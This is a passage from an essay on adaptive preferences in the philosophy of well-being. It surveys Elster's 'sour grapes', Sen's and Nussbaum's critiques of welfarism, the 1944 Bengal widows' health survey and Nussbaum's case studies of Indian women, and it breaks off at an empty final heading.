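# Adaptive Preferences and the Case Against Defining Benefit by a Person's Attitudes

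## Theories that define benefit by a person's attitudes, and the problem adaptation raises

An adaptive preference is one that a person holds at least partly because the alternatives are unavailable, or seem to be. The usual example is Aesop's fable *The Fox and the Grapes*, in which a fox wants some grapes, fails to reach them, and decides that they are sour. Similarly, people who lack schooling, money or freedom sometimes come to want less of what they cannot have. From the 1980s onwards, the social theorist Jon Elster (who wrote about the phenomenon under the name "sour grapes"), the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used this fact to argue against a popular view of welfare, that people benefit simply by getting what they want or by being satisfied with what they get.

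Suppose a farmer fences in the orchard the next morning. If the grapes are in fact sweet and a thirsty fox would be better off for eating them, the fox loses something, whatever it now thinks of them. But if it has truly stopped wanting the grapes, the fence blocks nothing it wants and so may seem harmless. In the fable, the fox went after the grapes because it was thirsty, and deciding that they are sour does not relieve its thirst. It still has an unmet want, so even someone who measures harm entirely by the fox's own wants can hold that the fence harms it. The hard case is a fox that has lost the want altogether. Much of the dispute about human beings is over how many have lost their wants in this way and how many still have an underlying want that is unmet.

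### Attitude-based and objective theories

The dispute is about well-being, philosophers' term for how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry uses the phrase "good for" to distinguish this kind of value from others. For example, a gift to charity may be morally good, but that doesn't settle whether making it was good for the giver.

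An attitude-based, or subjective, theory of benefit holds that something is good for a person because that person wants it, prefers it, endorses it or is satisfied with it. An objective theory holds that some things, such as health, liberty, knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not that person wants them. The two kinds of theory can agree about nearly every actual life, since most people want to be healthy and to have friends. They disagree about why these things are good for people, but their conclusions differ only when what a person wants differs from what is supposedly good for them.

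Suppose a daughter pays for her father to take an evening class in astronomy. He goes to please her and learns a fair amount about stars, but he never cares about any of it. An objective theorist who counts knowledge as a good will think that what he learned made his life go slightly better. On an attitude-based theory, the learning did nothing for him in itself, though pleasing his daughter may have. Both sides agree that the knowledge would have been useful if he had needed it for something he wanted, but they disagree about whether it is good for him in its own right. Some philosophers take a hybrid position, on which knowledge is a good but benefits only those who want or enjoy it, so they too would deny that the learning in itself benefited the father.

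The best-known attitude-based theory is the preference satisfaction theory, on which a life goes better the more the person's preferences are met. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, distinguishes two ways of scoring a whole life. A summative theorist adds up every satisfied desire and subtracts every frustrated one, giving stronger desires more weight. A global theorist looks only at the person's desires about the life as a whole, and holds that the best life is the one the person most wants to lead. On the standard versions of both, a desire is fulfilled if the thing desired happens, whether or not the person feels anything when it does.

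Economists did much to spread the theory. Early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consisted of states of mind, which they measured indirectly through the strength of people's desires in money terms. Later economists instead defined welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. This definition was easier to apply, because economists could infer preferences from people's choices without having to compare pleasures.

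Other attitude-based theories define benefit by happiness, or by satisfaction with one's life. Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine shows how they differ from the preference satisfaction theory. The machine gives its user whatever experiences the user would most value, and the user cannot tell them from reality. A user who wanted to write a great novel feels as satisfied as any author but has written nothing. This is a fine life if only feeling satisfied counts, but the user's main desire is unmet, which the preference satisfaction theory counts against it. Preference theorists often cite the case as a reason to prefer their view to one based on happiness. Adaptation gives them no such advantage, because a person who has adapted completely feels content and also has what she wants.

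Sen's criticisms are often aimed at welfarism, the view that states of affairs should be judged only by how much utility, meaning happiness or satisfied desire, individuals have in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word more broadly, for the view that well-being is the only value, whatever well-being consists in. A person can hold an attitude-based theory of benefit and still reject welfarism, for instance by thinking that equality or rights also matter.

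### Why attitude-based theories attract people

Attitude-based theories appeal partly because they respect a person's own view of her life. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Heathwood quotes, spoke of "preference autonomy", the principle that the final test of what is good for an individual can only be that individual's own wants. A related attraction is that nobody gets to impose an ideal on others. Critics call objective theories élitist because these theories allow that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Some objective theorists respond by including autonomy in their list of goods, and others reply that an élitist theory can still be true.

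Another reason, probably the one philosophers rely on most, is the idea that a benefit has to matter to the person who receives it. Peter Railton gave this idea its usual form in 1986, when he wrote that what is valuable for a person must have some connection with what that person would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive, if rational and aware. Philosophers call this the resonance constraint, or internalism about well-being. Heathwood finds it hard to believe that we can benefit someone with things that leave her unimpressed and will never interest her, and the example of the father in the astronomy class gives this view some support. But Railton's condition that the person be rational and aware is a large concession, because it includes attitudes that the person does not have now and would have only with better information or clearer thinking. Many defenders of attitude-based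 theories have appealed to such attitudes to deal with adaptation.

Heathwood also argues that the preference theorist can account for the goods on the objective theorist's list. Virtually everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which would explain why they look like universal goods. If a strange person had no interest in them at all, Heathwood thinks it at least as plausible that they would do that person no good as that they would do some.

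An old objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Aristotle, is that preference theories get the order of explanation backwards. We want to write a great novel because we think it is worth doing, not the other way around. If this is right, preference theories have a problem even if preferences never adapt. People who find the objection persuasive may still disagree about the fox who stops wanting the grapes he cannot reach.

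### The argument from adaptive preferences

Heathwood, who has defended desire theories elsewhere, raises adaptation at the end of his survey and leaves it unanswered there. Someone who cannot get what he really wants may fit his preferences to his predicament, and if he succeeds he is getting everything he wants. That seems an unfortunate situation, and the theory may have no way of saying why. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

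1. A person's attitudes can shift because options are closed to her.
2. After the shift she is satisfied with less, and has most or all of what she now wants.
3. On an attitude-based theory, a person in that position is well off.
4. She is not well off.
5. So attitude-based theories of benefit are false.

The argument works as a counterexample, so it needs only one case. Adaptation of this kind may be rare, provided that it can happen and that premise 4 is true of someone to whom it happens. But the rest of the argument does not support premise 4, which is a judgement about a case, and a reader who already believes that a contented life is a good one may not share it.

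The argument also needs to specify what "well off" is being compared with. Suppose a woman has ten desires of equal strength, five of which are satisfied. If each satisfied desire adds one point and each frustrated desire subtracts one, her score is 5 − 5 = 0. If she then gives up the five frustrated desires, her score rises to 5. Had all ten been satisfied, it would have been 10. A summative theorist must therefore say that adapting did her good, but can also say that she is worse off than she would have been with the options open, which grants most of the critic's point. The harder case for the theory is one where she replaces the lost desires with five new ones for things she already has. Her score is then 10, and she appears no worse off than if the options had stayed open. A global theorist faces the same difficulty once she comes to prefer her present life, as a whole, to any other.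 Premises 3 and 4 should therefore be about whether she is as well off as she would have been had the options stayed open, since few critics need to deny that resignation hurts less than frustration.

Defenders of attitude-based theories, and some of their allies, have replied by denying different premises:

- Those who count only informed or autonomous preferences deny premise 3, because a preference that closed options produced may not be one that counts.
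- Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, also denies premise 3, but on the ground that a person's well-being was never limited to her adapted attitudes.
- Those who hold that deprived people do not prefer their deprivation deny premise 2: these people are making the best of a bad set of options and would still rather have more.
- Those who locate the fault in what a person prefers, and not in how she came to prefer it, deny premise 4 wherever she has settled for something worth having.
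- Bruckner (2009), in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences*, puts pressure on premise 4 by arguing that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and sorts them by the person's own appraisal of them.

Bruckner's conclusion bears on premise 4 only with an extra step, because it can be rational to pursue the best available option even when it is a misfortune that nothing better was available.

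Premise 1 is the least controversial, and there is some evidence for it beyond the philosophers' examples. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns reports Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study that followed people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation and experience of inequality strongly influenced who chose to stay. This is good evidence that hardship shapes what people aim for, but it gives premise 2 much less support because it does not show that those who left were content. Robeyns also cites David Clark, who concluded in 2009 that evidence from development studies gave only limited support to the idea that poor people adapt in this way.

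### Three questions the debate runs together

Writers on adaptation move between three questions: what is good for a person, what evidence anyone has of it, and what a government or a helper should act on. The numbered argument is only about the first, but much of what people say to support it is about the other two.

In *Which Problem of Adaptation?*, van der Deijl (2017) separates two arguments that critics of happiness surveys tend to merge. In the "axiological" argument, adapted people are a counterexample to theories that identify well-being with a mental state, much as in the numbered argument. In the "epistemic" argument, adaptation makes happiness or satisfaction hard to measure. For example, a woman who has had back pain for twenty years might rate her life eight out of ten because an eight has come to mean a day without a bad attack. If the pain still spoils hours of every day,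 her answer overstates how happy she is. Someone who thinks well-being is just happiness can then agree that she is badly off and conclude that the survey mismeasured her happiness. Van der Deijl considers the epistemic argument the more serious threat to measures of happiness and satisfaction. He also finds support for both arguments in Sen, who in one book faults happiness as too shallow a criterion of well-being and in another warns that our perceptions may blind us to deprivations we really have. Only the first of these criticisms counts against an attitude-based theory.

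Economists who infer people's preferences from their choices cannot tell from those choices whether someone wants an option she has never had. If she has never had a school to go to, her choices would look the same whether she still wanted to go or had stopped wanting to.

A theory of what is good for people also does not settle what to do for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so a person could hold a highly élitist theory and also a strict rule against interfering in anyone's life for their own good. Someone with a thoroughly attitude-based theory might still want the state to build schools where nobody is asking for them, on grounds of justice or because silence is poor evidence of what people want. And one can object to distributing public money according to reported happiness without holding any view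 about what well-being is, because it would be unfair for people who have learned to complain less to receive less.

Adopting an objective theory does not remove the problem of adaptation either. Sen and Nussbaum propose to assess lives by capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be something, such as being well nourished. Robeyns identifies two ways adaptation can still distort such an assessment. If a community draws up its own list of important capabilities, a group that has grown up expecting little may leave out things it could in fact have. A woman may also pass up a real opportunity because she believes it is not for her. An observer who respects her choice, as the capability approach requires by default, will then record a free decision. For small projects, Robeyns recommends discussing this with the people concerned, but in a large dataset an analyst can at most check whether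 aspirations vary systematically with things like class, caste or gender.

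## Elster's sour grapes: when a preference forms because an option is out of reach

Elster asked why people's wants should settle a public choice between options if the range of options has already shaped those wants. He raised the question in an essay for *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), a collection that Sen edited with the philosopher Bernard Williams, and again in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). He was writing against utilitarians, who judge a policy by how much utility it produces. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from a fox who no longer wants them, but it is circular to justify the exclusion by a preference that the exclusion produced.

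This complaint is about what can justify an allocation, so it can hold even if the fox is not badly off. Elster thinks it applies to every theory of justice that takes people's wants into account. Even John Rawls's theory, which is about distributing "primary goods" such as income and liberties instead of utility, has to rely on preferences to compare two bundles of goods when neither is better in every respect.

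### How the mechanism works

Elster uses "adaptive preference" more narrowly than most later writers. For him, a preference is adaptive only if it changed through a process the person was unaware of. Wanting many things one cannot have creates tension, which a causal process may relieve without the person deciding anything. The psychologist Leon Festinger called this the reduction of cognitive dissonance. Elster attributes the change to a drive rather than to a desire about one's own desires, which a person could act on deliberately. To make such drives more believable, he cites the opposite case of someone who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. Nobody would choose to have such preferences, so something other than choice must produce them.

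The process usually works by lowering a person's opinion of what they cannot have. A man in a disappointing marriage, for example, might dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him. The process also tends to go too far, leaving people meeker than their situation requires. Here Elster follows the historian Paul Veyne, who wrote about authority in classical antiquity. Subjects could end their frustration just by giving up hope of better rulers, but they may go on to glorify the rulers they have.

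### What Elster separates it from

Several other processes leave people wanting roughly what they can get, and Elster thinks most of them are harmless. One is learning from experience. Sen had written in 1975 that a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city may not stay reluctant once he has moved. Elster points out that the labourer might change his mind because he has found out what city life is like, or because he has just got used to it and resigned himself. Elster's test is to send him back to the farm. If he has learned something, he will still prefer the city, but if he has adapted, he will prefer whichever place he is in. Elster doesn't regard this test as infallible, since addiction can also change preferences irreversibly and people can lose a preference they acquired by learning.

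Utilitarians can handle preferences that change through learning by giving more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both lives. Elster imagines a policy of rearing people in the countryside every second year, though he suspects it would leave them better informed but with less character. Preferences that reverse when a person's situation changes are harder to handle. An ordinal utilitarian, who uses only people's rankings, has one ranking when the person lives in the country and the opposite one when they live in the city, and no reason to pick either. A cardinal utilitarian, who thinks amounts of satisfaction can be added up, can at least compare country life with country wants to city life with city wants.

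Elster's second contrast is with precommitment, which means deliberately restricting one's own options. Some people marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. They too want what they can have, but they narrowed their options to suit what they already wanted, whereas in sour grapes the want forms because the options are already narrow. Precommitment can turn into sour grapes, because a couple who married to stay together may, years later, want to stay together only because leaving has become so difficult. Elster adds that other people refuse to marry for this reason, to be sure their love is not an adaptation.

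Elster has the most trouble distinguishing sour grapes from character planning, his term for deliberately reshaping one's wants to fit what one can have. A person who notices that he is frustrated, and understands why, can set about changing what he wants, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. Elster approves of this and thinks it often has better results, because planners tend to place more value on what they have, while people with sour grapes tend to place less value on what they lack. Suppose a man gets 4 units of satisfaction from his job and would get 10 from a promotion that his employer has refused him. The gap of 6 disappears if he comes to value the promotion at only 4, but he still has only 4. It also disappears if he learns to enjoy his free evenings until his present job gives him 10. These are only tendencies, though, and Elster says that in general the only way to distinguish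 the two is to look at how the want actually formed.

The same man might instead tell himself that his superiors passed him over because they fear his ability. He then has a false belief about his situation but wants the job as much as ever. Elster calls this wishful thinking or rationalisation, and distinguishes it from deciding that the top job isn't worth having. This distinction makes the fable an awkward example of adaptive preference. In La Fontaine's French version the fox says that the grapes are too green, which is a mistake about the grapes, and he may like ripe ones as much as he always did. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, also argues that the fox's belief is what's irrational, since he has no evidence of how the grapes taste. A preference theorist who counts only informed preferences can correct for a mistake about ripeness, but less easily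 for a real change of taste, because the fox may then have all his facts right.

Elster also sets aside wants that other people have deliberately instilled, which he condemns outright.

### Autonomy and the freedom to do otherwise

Elster's main objection to sour grapes is that the resulting wants are not autonomous, meaning roughly that they are not the person's own. He approaches autonomy through freedom, starting from Isaiah Berlin's point that if freedom were just the ability to do what one wants, a ruler could make people free by conditioning them to want less. Elster replies that a person is free when she can do everything she *autonomously* wants to do. This definition needs a criterion for autonomous wants, which he says he cannot provide. He can list many processes that make a want non-autonomous, but he is not confident that a want is autonomous just because none of them produced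 it.

Elster offers a way to rule out adaptation. If a woman wants to go to church, is free to go, and knows she is free to stay away, then necessity cannot explain why she wants to go, although some other disreputable process might. Wanting things that are out of reach is weaker evidence of the same kind, since a person with many unmet wants evidently doesn't adjust all her wants to what she can get. Neither test defines adaptation, because someone may love, for good reasons, the only village she could ever have lived in. Elster says only that we may suspect adaptation when a person's best available option is also the one she would rank first if everything were available.

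The freedom test and the reversibility test both go wrong when an adapted preference outlasts the constraint that caused it. A woman who grew up when the law barred women from practising medicine might still have no wish to be a doctor after the law changes. She is now free to train and free not to, so she passes the freedom test. Her preference did not reverse when the option opened, so by the reversibility test she looks like someone who has learned from experience, although she has learned nothing about being a doctor. Elster does conclude that ethics must take account of the history of people's wants, and in her case only that history would reveal the problem.

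He also proposes, "quite tentatively", a formal condition on autonomous preferences. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of available options, and let P₁ and P₂ mean "strictly prefers" as the person ranks things when facing each set. Then there should be no options x and y for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

Elster allows a person to become indifferent between things she used to rank, or to rank things she used to be indifferent between, but not to reverse a ranking. A fox who gives up on grapes has no reason to start preferring strawberries to raspberries if he always preferred raspberries. Elster also describes a civilian who would most like to be free, then to be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and last to be a guard there. Once inside the camp, he ranks being a guard first, freedom second and being a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still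 ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have credited him with Stoic self-mastery.

This cannot be a full account of autonomy either, because learning sometimes reverses a ranking too. The labourer who tries the city and discovers that he likes it violates the condition, yet Elster thinks his new preference is the better guide.

### The Industrial Revolution

Elster applies this to whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. He compares three states of society: x is pre-industrial, y is the industrial society that replaced it, and z is a society in which people enjoy more of the benefits of industry. He only stipulates how satisfied people might have been in each state, and doesn't claim to have measured it. The totals below are invented, but they meet his conditions.

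| State of society | Total satisfaction, given pre-industrial wants | Total satisfaction, given industrial wants |
|---|---|---|
| x (pre-industrial) | 100 | 40 |
| y (industrial) | 80 | 70 |
| z (more industrial benefits) | 75 | 90 |

Before industrialisation, people have x, the state they most want. Afterwards they have y and prefer it to x, but they want z even more and cannot have it, and their satisfaction has fallen from 100 to 70. They might say, as Elster puts it, "We were happier before we got these fancy new things", and add that they would be miserable without them now.

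An ordinal utilitarian cannot recommend either option, because x beats y on the old rankings and y beats x on the new ones. A cardinal utilitarian compares 100 with 70 and must conclude that industrialisation was a mistake. Elster finds this unacceptable. He regards the new wants as a release from adaptation, and denies that the smallest loss of welfare must always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. He argues that just as we do not want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, we should not want people to tranquillise themselves by adapting. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who thought pre-industrial life cosy but unworthy of human beings. Elster accepts that the pursuit of material goods becomes a kind of addiction at some point, but he thinks early industrial Britain had not reached it.

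Elster admits that his argument has a gap, because the industrial workers' frustration might have come from inflated hopes rather than new wants. *The American Soldier*, a study of United States troops in the Second World War, found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive expectations, while Elster suggests that the better odds might have released the soldiers from sour grapes. If Merton's kind of explanation also fits the industrial workers, a utilitarian can discount frustration that rests on irrational beliefs, and y may no longer rank below x. Elster replies that the case against utilitarianism shouldn't depend on empirical facts like these, and that even a realistic hope of getting ahead can make people acutely dissatisfied. He says he isn't fully confident in either reply.

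Elster's own formal condition also does not identify which wants were adapted. The population ranked x above y beforehand and y above x afterwards, which shows only that something is wrong with at least one of the two sets of wants. To show that the old wants were the adapted ones, Elster has to rely on the other sign, that people now want something beyond their reach.

Even if the example succeeds, it does not refute an attitude-based theory of benefit. Elster describes the industrial population as worse off, and weighs their gain in autonomy against that loss. He measures how well off people are by how far their wants are satisfied, so a preference satisfaction theorist could accept every step of his argument and reject only welfarism. (He may not use this measure consistently, since he remarks in a footnote that adaptive preferences detract from welfare.) To conclude that the contented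 pre-industrial villager is badly off, one has to add either that autonomy is part of well-being or that satisfying a non-autonomous want does a person less good.

### What is wrong with the process?

Either addition needs an explanation of why sour grapes is a bad way to form a preference, which is hard to give because Elster doesn't define autonomy. In the book he treats it as a "mere residual", whatever remains after removing the desires that irrational processes have shaped. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular. Elster wants us to learn what autonomy is from cases such as sour grapes, but we would already have to know what it is to explain why sour grapes undermines it.

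Nussbaum objects that the process is often harmless. Children who want to fly drop the wish when they realise that they can't, and are better off without it. Someone who dreams of becoming a great opera singer may give up the dream because they don't have the voice. In both cases the wish fades because it can't be fulfilled, often without any deliberate effort, as Elster describes. He could hardly reply that the child has learned from experience, because the child hasn't found out what flying would be like.

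Elster's original question largely withstands this objection. Nobody decides who gets to fly, so nobody could defend such a decision by pointing to the child's contentment. But if a conservatory refused to train girls and then defended the refusal by observing that few girls wanted to sing, its defense would be circular. Nussbaum's point still seems right as an objection to a general theory about which preferences are defective. A preference can form in the way Elster describes without leaving the person worse off, so Nussbaum concludes that we also have to look at what the person gave up.

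Breakey defends adaptation more broadly. He uses "Hellenistic adaptation" to mean dropping a desire that stands in the way of one's happiness because it is unlikely to be fulfilled. He says this can range from a Stoic regimen to a largely unconscious change, with most cases falling in between. A man who burns his old photographs, or tells himself to grow up, has some idea of what he is doing, and Breakey sees no reason to deny that the man is acting autonomously. Sandven's *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) also rejects Elster's view that fitting one's desires to what one can achieve is incompatible with autonomy and rationality.

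Breakey suspects that the person in Elster's own examples still wants the thing he can't have, but has got into the habit of thinking only about its defects and has worked up scorn for it. This would explain both the overshooting and the quick reversal, since he can drop the scorn as soon as the promotion or the grapes become available. The explanation is a conjecture about imagined cases, and no experiment supports it. If it is correct, though, Elster's clearest cases are easy for a preference theorist. These people have an unmet want, like the fox who is still thirsty, and the theory already counts that as bad for them.

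Colburn agrees with Elster that the fault is a loss of autonomy, and tries to supply the missing explanation. He first considers three ways to read Elster's distinction between sour grapes and character planning, and rejects them all:

- Elster calls sour grapes a causal process, but character planning has causes too.
- Sour grapes is unconscious, but so is the formation of most preferences. People rarely cultivate a desire for food or sleep on purpose, and these desires are no threat to their autonomy.
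- Elster says that drives shape preferences in sour grapes, while meta-preferences (preferences about which preferences to have) shape them in character planning. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife whose upbringing taught her to be obedient does not want to wash the dishes, and wishes that she had no such disobedient wants. If the wish unconsciously suppresses the want, a meta-preference has shaped her preference, but she hardly seems more autonomous for it.

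Bovens (1992) proposed an earlier repair in *Sour grapes and character planning*, arguing that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. Colburn sets this proposal aside because he thinks it leads Bovens to ignore some important kinds of adaptation.

Colburn proposes that sour grapes is a covert influence, meaning that it explains a person's preference and she is necessarily unaware that it does. He takes autonomy to require that people decide for themselves what to prefer, which they do to a lesser extent when they are covertly influenced. We can apply the idea by imagining that the person finds out. If the fox realised that he called the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could hardly go on thinking them sour. Hunger isn't covert in this way, because a man who realises that he wants lunch because his stomach is empty still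 wants lunch.

Requiring the process to be covert separates sour grapes from character planning, as Elster wanted, because people who plan their characters know what they are doing. It also excludes many of the cases that Nussbaum had in mind. For example, an adult can cheerfully say that she stopped wanting to fly because people can't, and saying so does not bring the wish back.

Covertness is less useful for deciding who is badly off, and the philosopher Dale Dorsey doubts that any explanation in terms of autonomy can do that. A failed singer may have persuaded himself, without noticing, that opera is tedious. If he is now a happy and successful teacher, it is hard to see how the self-persuasion harmed him. A woman might say openly that she stopped wanting an education because girls in her village never got one and longing for it would have made her miserable. She knows where her preference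 came from and keeps it, so by Colburn's condition there is nothing wrong with how she formed it. If she is still badly off, the reason must be something other than a hidden influence, and the obvious candidate is that she never went to school.

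## Sen and Nussbaum on people content with deprivation

Sen and Nussbaum focus less than Elster on how a person came to want little, and more on what she goes without. Sen was also arguing with fellow economists, who commonly measured how well people live by their utility. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has taught him to be. Sen asks whether anyone could really believe that he is doing well just because he is happy.

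### How contentment hides deprivation

Sen agrees that happiness makes a life better. He denies that nothing else does.

The word "utility" adds a complication, because economists use it in two ways. Some treat utility as the thing that is valuable in itself, while others use it only to rank other things, such as meals or houses, by which of them a person would rather have. Sen points out that the two uses can give opposite answers even if a person's tastes never change. Suppose a woman gets 10 units of satisfaction a day from full meals and would get 4 from half meals. Years of scarcity teach her to enjoy all food more, so that she would now get 16 from full meals and gets 12 from half meals, which are all she has. Her satisfaction has risen from 10 to 12, but she has always preferred full meals to half meals, so by her own ranking she has lost something. (These numbers are invented, and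 Sen's own example runs in the other direction, with a person who comes to enjoy everything less.)

This kind of contentment is a problem for people who equate benefit with satisfaction, but a preference theorist can still say that the woman is worse off. For his objection to apply to preference theorists too, Sen has to argue that deprived people also come to want less.

Sen thinks that poor people may lack the courage to want things that better-off people want with easy confidence, and that they come to terms with inequality by "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen 1987) gives several reasons. Deprived people may be used to inequality, may not know that society could be different, may have lost hope or resigned themselves to fate, or may think the existing order legitimate. A person who sees her prospects this way has good reason to enjoy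 small mercies and to want only what seems feasible, since this spares her much disappointment. Her deprivation then hardly shows in a measure of happiness or desire fulfilment, but she is still underfed or overworked. Sen concludes that this is an embarrassment for utilitarianism, and for welfarism in general.

People can become content with deprivation without deceiving themselves. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, notes that the beggars and housewives in Sen's examples do not obviously fool themselves, and that many such people know they are suffering and work hard to suppress it. A woman who deliberately reduces her wants is what Elster calls a character planner. Elster would largely approve of her, but Sen would answer that she is still hungry.

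Sen also distinguishes desiring from valuing. He sees nothing odd in a person saying that she still values something she has learnt to be happy without, and he suggests that poor people may stop desiring things out of hopelessness while valuing them as much as ever. He objects that the strength of their desires is a poor guide to what they would value "on serious and fearless reflection". A philosopher who defined benefit by what people value, or would value on reflection, could accept all of this and keep an attitude-based theory. To refute that philosopher, Sen needs an example of someone who no longer values what she lacks, even after reflection.

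The 1987 paper comes closer to such a case. Some writers had argued that the idea of personal welfare has no application in traditional societies such as rural India, where a woman might find a question about her own welfare unintelligible, or answer it by describing her family's. Sen replies that such perceptions change when women enter politics or take paid work, and that being ill or undernourished is bad for a woman whether or not she is inclined to discuss it. He also distinguishes a person's well-being from her success as an agent, meaning how far she achieves whatever goals she has. A mother who gives her food to her children may get exactly what she most wants. On Sen's view that is success as an agent, and her own well-being may still be low. (A preference theorist can say something similar by counting only her desires about her own life.)

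Sen argues further that a woman's low opinion of her own needs can help to cause her deprivation. He treats a household as a bargain in which husband and wife both gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gains. In a well-known solution to such problems, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, they choose the division that maximises the product of their two gains. Suppose they have 10 units of food together and would have 2 each if they separated. If her share is x, the product is

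(x − 2)(8 − x),

which is largest when x = 5. Now suppose she believes that 3 units are all she needs, so that she sees no gain in having more. If we measure the gains by what each of them believes to be in their interest, the product is largest when x = 3. She gets 3 units, her husband gets 7, and she has no complaint. The figures are only an illustration, since Sen commits himself just to the direction of the effect: other things being equal, a person who attaches less value to her own well-being tends to get a worse deal. She also tends to do worse if a breakup would leave her with less, or if the family thinks she contributes less.

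Sen proposes looking at a person's capabilities and functionings rather than utility. Functionings are the things she actually manages to do or be. One of his examples, taken from Adam Smith, is appearing in public without shame. Counting possessions would not be enough, because a poor man who buys and eats more food than another may still be more undernourished if he has a parasitic disease. Sen thinks it obvious that the man with the disease has the lower standard of living.

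Information about functionings can also reveal deprivation that nobody complains of. When Sen was writing, there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only 97 in developing countries. He calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's. But an assessor who uses functionings still has to decide how much each one matters. If one woman is better nourished than another and no worse off otherwise, the comparison is easy, but if the other woman is better educated, somebody has to weigh nutrition against education. Sen does not want that weighing to depend on feelings that may come from accepting traditional priorities without question.

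### The survey after the Bengal famine

Sen's best-known evidence is a survey from 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health questioned people in an area near Calcutta, including many widows and widowers. *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001) reports that 45.6% of the widowers rated their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) puts the figure for widowers at 48.5%. The widows were more deprived, and Begon reports that malnutrition and related health problems were more common among them. The economist Robert Jensen writes that people in India also often avoid widows as bad luck and make them unwelcome at social events and religious festivals.

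A government that distributed health care according to these answers would have favoured the widowers, so the survey is good evidence against doing that. It is weaker evidence about what the widows wanted, because the question was about their health. A widow who thought her health was fine may still have wanted more to eat. If she wanted to be healthy and was not, she had an unmet want without recognising it, and a preference theorist can count that as bad for her. The survey is a bigger problem for someone who equates benefit with satisfaction, but rating one's health as good is not quite the same as being satisfied with it, let alone with one's life.

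The gap also has several possible explanations. The widows may have judged their health by a lower standard, which is Sen's interpretation, or they may have felt less entitled to complain to an interviewer. The two percentages also don't show whether the widowers were older or how ill any particular widow was.

More recent research supports Sen's general suspicion of self-reports. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* cites surveys in which richer Indians report more illness than poorer ones, although poorer Indians typically fare worse on life expectancy and mortality. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared self-reports with diagnostic test results for the same people and found that the self-reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease.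 But people can have high blood pressure without feeling anything, so some of this gap is probably ignorance rather than adaptation. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, point out that self-reports still predict mortality, even though people's expectations affect them. They also found, in data on elderly Indians from 1995–96, that the region a woman lived in generally had a significant effect on how she perceived her health.

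### Jayamma, Vasanti and the women of Andhra Pradesh

Nussbaum relies more on conversations she had with women in India, which give a fuller picture of what the women thought. Jayamma, who lived in Kerala, carried bricks on her head at a kiln for decades. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion, but Jayamma did not protest. Her husband spent his wages on himself, so she had to support the children on hers. She also did all the housework. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma took this to be how things were and wasted no energy wishing for anything else. She did not think of herself as someone with rights, and did not seem to think that anyone was wronging her.

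Vasanti, from the state of Gujarat, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that women who depend on men have to put up with it. She didn't think of it as a violation of her rights. Eventually she left him, and by the time she met Nussbaum she had firm views about bodily integrity and was helping other battered women take their cases to the police.

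The third case concerns severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before the government started a consciousness-raising programme there, they apparently felt no anger about this. They did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy, since they had never known anything else. After the programme they were much less content, and petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a visiting health worker.

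None of these women is much like the fox. Nussbaum notes that Elster is concerned with people who give up a desire they once had, whereas Sen is also concerned with lifelong habituation. The women of Andhra Pradesh had no earlier desire for clean water, and so perhaps no frustration for an unconscious drive to relieve. Elster's formal condition on autonomous preferences could not be used to identify a problem here, because it requires comparing a person's rankings under two sets of options, and these women had lived with only one.

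The cases also differ in ways that matter to a defender of attitude-based theories. Vasanti thought the abuse was bad, so she plausibly had an unmet want all along but did not believe she was entitled to anything better. The women of Andhra Pradesh did not know they were malnourished, so a theorist who counts only informed preferences can say that they would have wanted more food if they had known. Jayamma's case is harder to explain in either of these ways, assuming she knew what the men earned. But the main evidence that she had no wish to earn as much is that she neither complained nor seemed upset, and a worker may keep quiet because complaining is useless. The philosopher H. E. Baber interprets cases like these as people making the best of bad options.

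The programme in Andhra Pradesh is a problem for anyone who measures benefit by satisfaction, because it made the women discontented before it brought them any water. A welfarist can still defend the programme if the protests succeeded and the women ended up happier. If the local government had ignored the protests, the welfarist would have to say that the programme had made the women worse off. Elster's example of the industrial workers raises the same difficulty, although those workers had lost a life they liked, and these women had lost only the belief that their life was normal.

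### Intrinsic worth and the middle position

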